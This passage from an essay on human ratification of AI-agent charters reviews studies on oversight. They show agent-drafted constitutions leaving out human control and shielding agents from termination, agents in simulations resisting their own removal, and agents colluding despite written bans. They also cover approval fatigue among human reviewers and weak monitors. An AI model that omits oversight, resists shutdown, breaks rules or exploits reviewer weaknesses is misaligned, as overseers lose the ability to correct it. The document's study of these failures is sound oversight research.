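This is mostly a matter of drafting. The model clause covers the obvious gaps, such as changed definitions, but it can't cover a clause that weakens because the world changes, as when the agents start producing more logs than anyone can read.

Humans also have to put an oversight clause into the charter in the first place. In *Can AI agents make law?*, AI agents drafted 40 constitutions for a community of agents, and only 13 mentioned humans in any provision. Thirty-eight contained rules about ending an agent, usually to protect it. Only 18 of these 86 clauses specified who could decide to end an agent.

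These drafts are weak evidence that agents would resist human control, because the researchers' instructions steered the agents towards rights such as protection from arbitrary termination. But the drafts suggest that agents may leave out human oversight unless someone asks for it. The humans should therefore write the oversight and ratification clauses before they give the agents any power to amend the charter.

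### Do voters understand a change that takes effect later?

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) describes GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation in which five AI agents share a fishery. Each agent needs seven units of fish per round, and one that runs out of fish and savings drops out for good. The agents write laws as short computer programs, which can limit catches, move savings or remove a member. Software tests each law on a copy of the fishery and shows voters a preview of its effects. The law passes if a majority approves.

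Across the main games, agents passed 1.6% of the laws whose preview named a member to remove. They passed 7.1% of the laws whose preview showed nobody leaving because the conditions for removal had not yet arisen. The two groups of laws may have differed in other ways too, so Rehm took one law from one of the games, edited it to remove a member either immediately or in a later round, and put both versions to agents running on eight different models.

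The agents approved the law 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% when the removal came later. Rehm also tested matching laws that helped the selected agent instead of removing it. Compared with these, the removal laws received 52 percentage points less support when the removal was immediate, but only 8 points less when it was deferred.

Most of the voters had noticed the removal. Among agents voting on the deferred version, two thirds of those given a one-sentence summary of the law mentioned the removal when they explained their vote, as did 80% of those given the full program. Approval of the deferred removal fell from 74% with the summary to 35% with the program, but approval of the immediate removal also fell, from 12% to 4%. Adding a truthful line that named the future victim lowered approval of the deferred removal to 33%, still about four times the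 rate for an immediate removal.

All the voters were AI agents, so this result only suggests what to test in human ratifiers. Researchers could ask people to ratify either an immediate cut in oversight or the same cut triggered by a future event, then compare approval rates. Until then, it would be sensible for the ballot to describe delayed effects as prominently as immediate ones.

Another of Rehm's experiments suggests that ratifiers should have a standard to apply. A note saying that removal required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning lowered approval for removing another agent by 28 points, compared with 10 points for a note saying that the removed agent would not survive. A charter could similarly list what the agents must prove before the board may approve a cut in oversight.

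The study also gives a reason not to leave shutdown rules to the agents alone. When the ballot named the agent that a deferred law would remove, approval fell by 39 points if that agent was the voter and by 6 if it was another agent. But these preferences were easy to change. When the fishery could not feed everyone, agents accepted their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

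### How well do people check AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents often approve actions they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before it ran commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% did so when it came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

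Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company had a commercial reason to publicise the result, since it was promoting an automated check that replaces most of these requests. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Still, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) mentioned fatigue as a factor, along with time, trust and how risky a task felt.

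Ratifying a charter amendment is more like reviewing a plan than approving a single command. Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People may look harder at rarer and more important decisions, although plans may also need more correction. Either way, a board that sees a few amendments a year should review them better than one that sees several a day.

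Giving reviewers better evidence also helps. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each. Half the requests would break a restriction the user had set. For example, a user might have told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A request to send the auditor a report looks harmless unless the reviewer knows the report contains the full invoices.

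| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised to show what the action would complete | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Reviewers did much better with the log than with the short description, but the further gain from organising the facts could be due to chance. Reviewers given the log or the organised facts also found the work more demanding. Even with the best version, people approved almost a quarter of the forbidden requests.

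Ratifiers with a long amendment to read may also rely on an AI summary. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) gave 2,004 people mock search results on disputed health issues. The summaries moved people's attitudes towards the position presented by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a small effect. Summaries had more influence on attitudes at the top of the page than in the middle.

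Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, found a similar effect of order among 278 people judging products such as cameras and dog leashes. An AI summary had more influence on people who read it before the customer reviews than on those who read it afterwards. Participants said the reviews were more helpful than the summary, and often underestimated how much the summary had affected them. Nobody knows how well this carries over to charter amendments, but ratifiers could easily guard against it by reading the amendment itself and writing down a provisional opinion before they see a summary.

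### Can an overseer lose the skill to oversee?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. People who leave routine work to a machine get less practice at it, but they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need that practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in industrial automation in 1983.

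Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. They argue that evaluating information from a search engine is different from authorising a series of an agent's actions while the work is under way. They also think agents' abilities are improving too quickly for people to keep up.

Their paper is an argument based on other people's research, much of it about people who regularly use automated systems at work. Members of a ratifying board might have a slightly different problem. If agents explain every amendment to them from the start, they may never learn to judge one unaided.

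Several remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would suit a board. Members could regularly examine the agents' work without AI help. Someone could also give the board test amendments with known faults to see whether it finds the faults, provided the test amendments could never take effect. If the board missed too many, its members would need training or replacement.

### Are ratifiers independent enough to refuse?

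Rules can keep agents from choosing the board, but the agents' arguments can still influence it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, asked people to make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and then showed them predictions from AI advisers. Participants who started with the right answer kept it 60% of the time when only one of the three advisers agreed with them, and 21% of the time when all three disagreed.

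The same pattern appeared when people predicted reoffending and the results of speed dates. Giving way to a unanimous panel was often reasonable, because the advisers were more likely to be right when they agreed. But a unanimous vote of 100 agents may be much weaker evidence than it looks, because if they all run on the same model and use the same information, they may all have made the same mistake.

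*Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reports a study in which 127 people discussed questions with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest when all three agents opposed them, and their confidence also rose quickly. Opinions moved less, and less consistently, on questions of value. An oversight amendment usually raises both kinds of question. For example, whether a new monitoring tool catches as many errors as the old one is a factual question, while how many missed errors are acceptable depends on people's values.

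The charter could require the agents to disclose which models they run on and whether they relied on the same evidence. Board members could record their own opinions knowing only that the amendment had passed, and see the vote count afterward. If no agent opposed the amendment, a person outside the assembly could prepare the case against it.

Money can also limit independence. A principal whose business would stop without the agents may be afraid to refuse them anything, much as the Taiwan government hardly dared to use its veto at the UN. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers not benefit from what they approve. The model clause only partly meets this standard because the principals elect five of the seven members, although those five cannot approve a change alone.

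### Does the written clause govern what agents do?

A rule can stay in the charter while agents ignore it. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of AI agents running competing firms. The agents repeatedly chose how much of several products to sell, and could earn more by dividing the market between them. The researchers ran 90 markets with no rules against collusion, 90 with a written ban in the agents' instructions, and 90 in which software enforced rules with warnings, fines and temporary suspensions.

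Severe collusion occurred in 50.0% of the markets without rules and 44.4% of those with only the written ban, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With enforcement, the rate fell to 5.6%. For two of the six combinations of models, average collusion was higher with the written ban than with no rules.

The ban was on collusion in a simple market, so we can't infer from the figures how often agents would break an oversight clause. They might obey one more readily if they lost nothing by doing so. But the result is a good reason not to treat ratification as a substitute for enforcement, since agents that profit from breaking an unenforced clause have no need to amend it.

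Humans also have to keep control of enforcement. The English bishops could ignore Parliament's veto over the Prayer Book because they controlled church discipline. If the agents decided which breaches of the charter to punish, the board's veto could fail in the same way.

### What more ratifiers would stop

Suppose a ratifier approves a harmful amendment with probability 0.3 and a useful one with probability 0.9. If three ratifiers judge independently and all must agree, a harmful amendment passes with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, and a useful one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The two extra ratifiers stop most of the harmful amendments that a single ratifier would pass, but they also block many useful ones.

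Whether adding ratifiers is worthwhile depends on how often harmful amendments come up and how much damage they do. If 10 of every 100 amendments are harmful, moving from one ratifier to three stops about 3 more harmful amendments and about 15 more useful ones. That is worthwhile only if a harmful amendment does nearly six times as much damage as losing a useful one. An amendment that ended human shutdown powers could easily do that much damage, but one that changed the format of a report would not.

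Unanimity is also an inefficient way to use several ratifiers. The table compares unanimity with other rules, using the same probabilities. The seven-member board follows the model clause, which requires approval from five members, including at least one of the two appointed members.

| Who must approve | Harmful amendments that pass | Useful amendments that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One ratifier | 30% | 90% |
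| All of three ratifiers | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| Any two of three ratifiers | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| The seven-member board | 2.8% | 96.8% |
| All of 27 ratifiers | Almost none | 5.8% |

The seven-member board stops nearly as many harmful amendments as three ratifiers who must all agree, while blocking far fewer useful ones. An amendment can still pass the board if two members mistakenly refuse it, whereas one refusal blocks it under unanimity.

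Requiring 27 ratifiers to agree blocks many amendments even when each is almost certain to approve. If each approves with probability 0.97, all 27 agree only 44% of the time. For a 90% chance of agreement, each would have to approve with probability 0.996. The EU's member states do better than this simple calculation suggests because they negotiate before they ratify and sometimes hold a second vote. A group of 27 principals would probably have to do the same.

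All these figures assume that the ratifiers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all read the same summary, which leaves out the harm for one harmful amendment in five. Each ratifier then approves that amendment with probability 0.9, the same as for a useful one, and approves the other harmful ones with probability 0.15. A single ratifier still approves 30% of harmful amendments overall. But three ratifiers who must agree unanimously now pass 14.9% of them instead of 2.7%, and the seven-member board passes 19.5% instead of 2.8%.

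Adding board members under the same five-sevenths rule would not help, because the new members would read the same summary. As the board grew, the share of harmful amendments that pass would rise towards 20%, the share for which the summary is misleading. If every ratifier followed the summary's recommendation, the number of ratifiers would make no difference, because they would all vote the same way.

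Anthropic's study shows that a second reviewer can add little. Its automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands and missed the other 116. The human testers blocked only 6 of those. If their mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have blocked about 16. Some of the commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

It may therefore be better to improve the evidence than to add ratifiers. If the seven board members voted independently and approved amendments at the rates Hossain and colleagues found with a short description, the board would pass about 31% of harmful amendments. With the organised evidence, it would pass about 1%, although the share of useful amendments that passed would fall from 98% to 93%. The individual approval rates come from decisions made in under a minute, so a real board's figures could be very different. But even a modest improvement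 in each member's judgement can greatly improve the board's decision, as long as the members do not all make the same mistakes.

### Delay, attention, concessions and outdated clauses

A veto can also delay needed changes, even when the ratifiers judge every amendment correctly. The model clause gives the board at least 30 days to consider a change. If the agents and the humans discovered that a protected definition prevented inspectors from examining a new kind of message, the faulty definition could stay in force for a month or more. A faster procedure for urgent repairs would help, but someone would have to decide what counted as urgent, and the board would miss more problems with less time to review.

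Careful review takes a lot of time. If the agents adopted one protected change a week and each of the board's seven members spent three hours on it, the members would spend a total of 1,092 hours a year on review. That is more than half of a full-time job, not counting the time needed to prepare the evidence. If the members spent less time on each change, approval would gradually become a formality. The time required for review is another reason to keep the protected text short.

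A veto also allows ratifiers to demand concessions. On the model board, any three members can block an amendment, and so can the two appointed members together. Either group could refuse a useful repair until the agents promised extra work for a favoured principal, as Hungary held up a loan to Ukraine over an oil pipeline. The single-subject rule does not cover private agreements, but requiring members to publish their reasons for refusing would make such bargaining harder to hide.

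Finally, a veto can help keep an outdated clause in force. The EU's AI Act shows how quickly rules on AI can become outdated. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before AI agents were in wide use, and it took effect in stages from August 2024 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The Act assumes that an AI system has clear limits when it enters use and that its risks then stay fairly stable. Agents that plan, use other software and adapt as they work do not fit those assumptions well.

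Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's human oversight duties are also poorly suited to systems designed to work mostly without people. EU lawmakers have since delayed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. An oversight clause for AI agents could become outdated just as fast, and either the agents or the board could then keep the old version in place.

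The charter could limit this drawback by protecting the human power itself and leaving technical details to rules that are easier to change. For instance, it could protect the right to inspect all messages without specifying the software inspectors must use.

### The case against a human veto

The strongest objection to human ratification is that the humans may be wrong. The agents may understand their own work better than a board that meets once a month, and they may have good reasons to change an inspection rule that wastes time or misses real faults. Anthropic's automated check caught more than six times as many dangerous commands as the human testers did. If machines can be better reviewers, giving people the final decision seems odd.

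The automated check is a better argument for having machines help review amendments than for letting them approve amendments, though it is a good argument for their help. Anthropic's check looked for actions that people had already decided were dangerous. An oversight amendment may change who makes such decisions, which is partly a question of authority. A machine reviewer might also share the agents' mistakes, especially if it ran on the same model. It could search an amendment for problems and report them to the board without the power to approve it.

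Principals may also be self-interested. Those paying for the agents might agree to weaker oversight because it lowers their costs, even if other people bear the risk. Or they might refuse to give up an inspection power because it lets them learn about a competitor's business. If AI agents turned out to have interests that matter morally, principals who profit from their work would be poor judges of those interests too.

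Because both the principals and the agents must consent, ratification can help even if the principals are no wiser or more honest than the agents and are often wrong, as long as the two don't make the same mistakes. A selfish board can keep a bad rule but cannot impose a worse one. This does little for people who suffer under the existing rule, so the board needs members who do not represent the principals.

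Mistaken refusals are also usually easier to correct than mistaken approvals. If the board wrongly refuses to relax an inspection rule, the agents can propose the change again after 180 days. If it wrongly approves an end to human shutdown powers, people may no longer be able to stop the agents when they discover the mistake. This argument is much weaker when the existing rule is doing serious harm, because every month of delay adds to the damage.

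Another objection is that better training will make the agents trustworthy, so the veto will have only drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training based on people's approval may reward agents for being agreeable and confident, even when that makes people less careful. If researchers found a reliable way to establish that agents were trustworthy, the board could ratify a weaker clause.

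These arguments support a veto over changes that would make later mistakes hard to detect or reverse, such as ending inspection or shutdown powers. They are much weaker support for a veto over how the agents divide up their work, where a bad rule is easier to fix and the agents may know more than the board.
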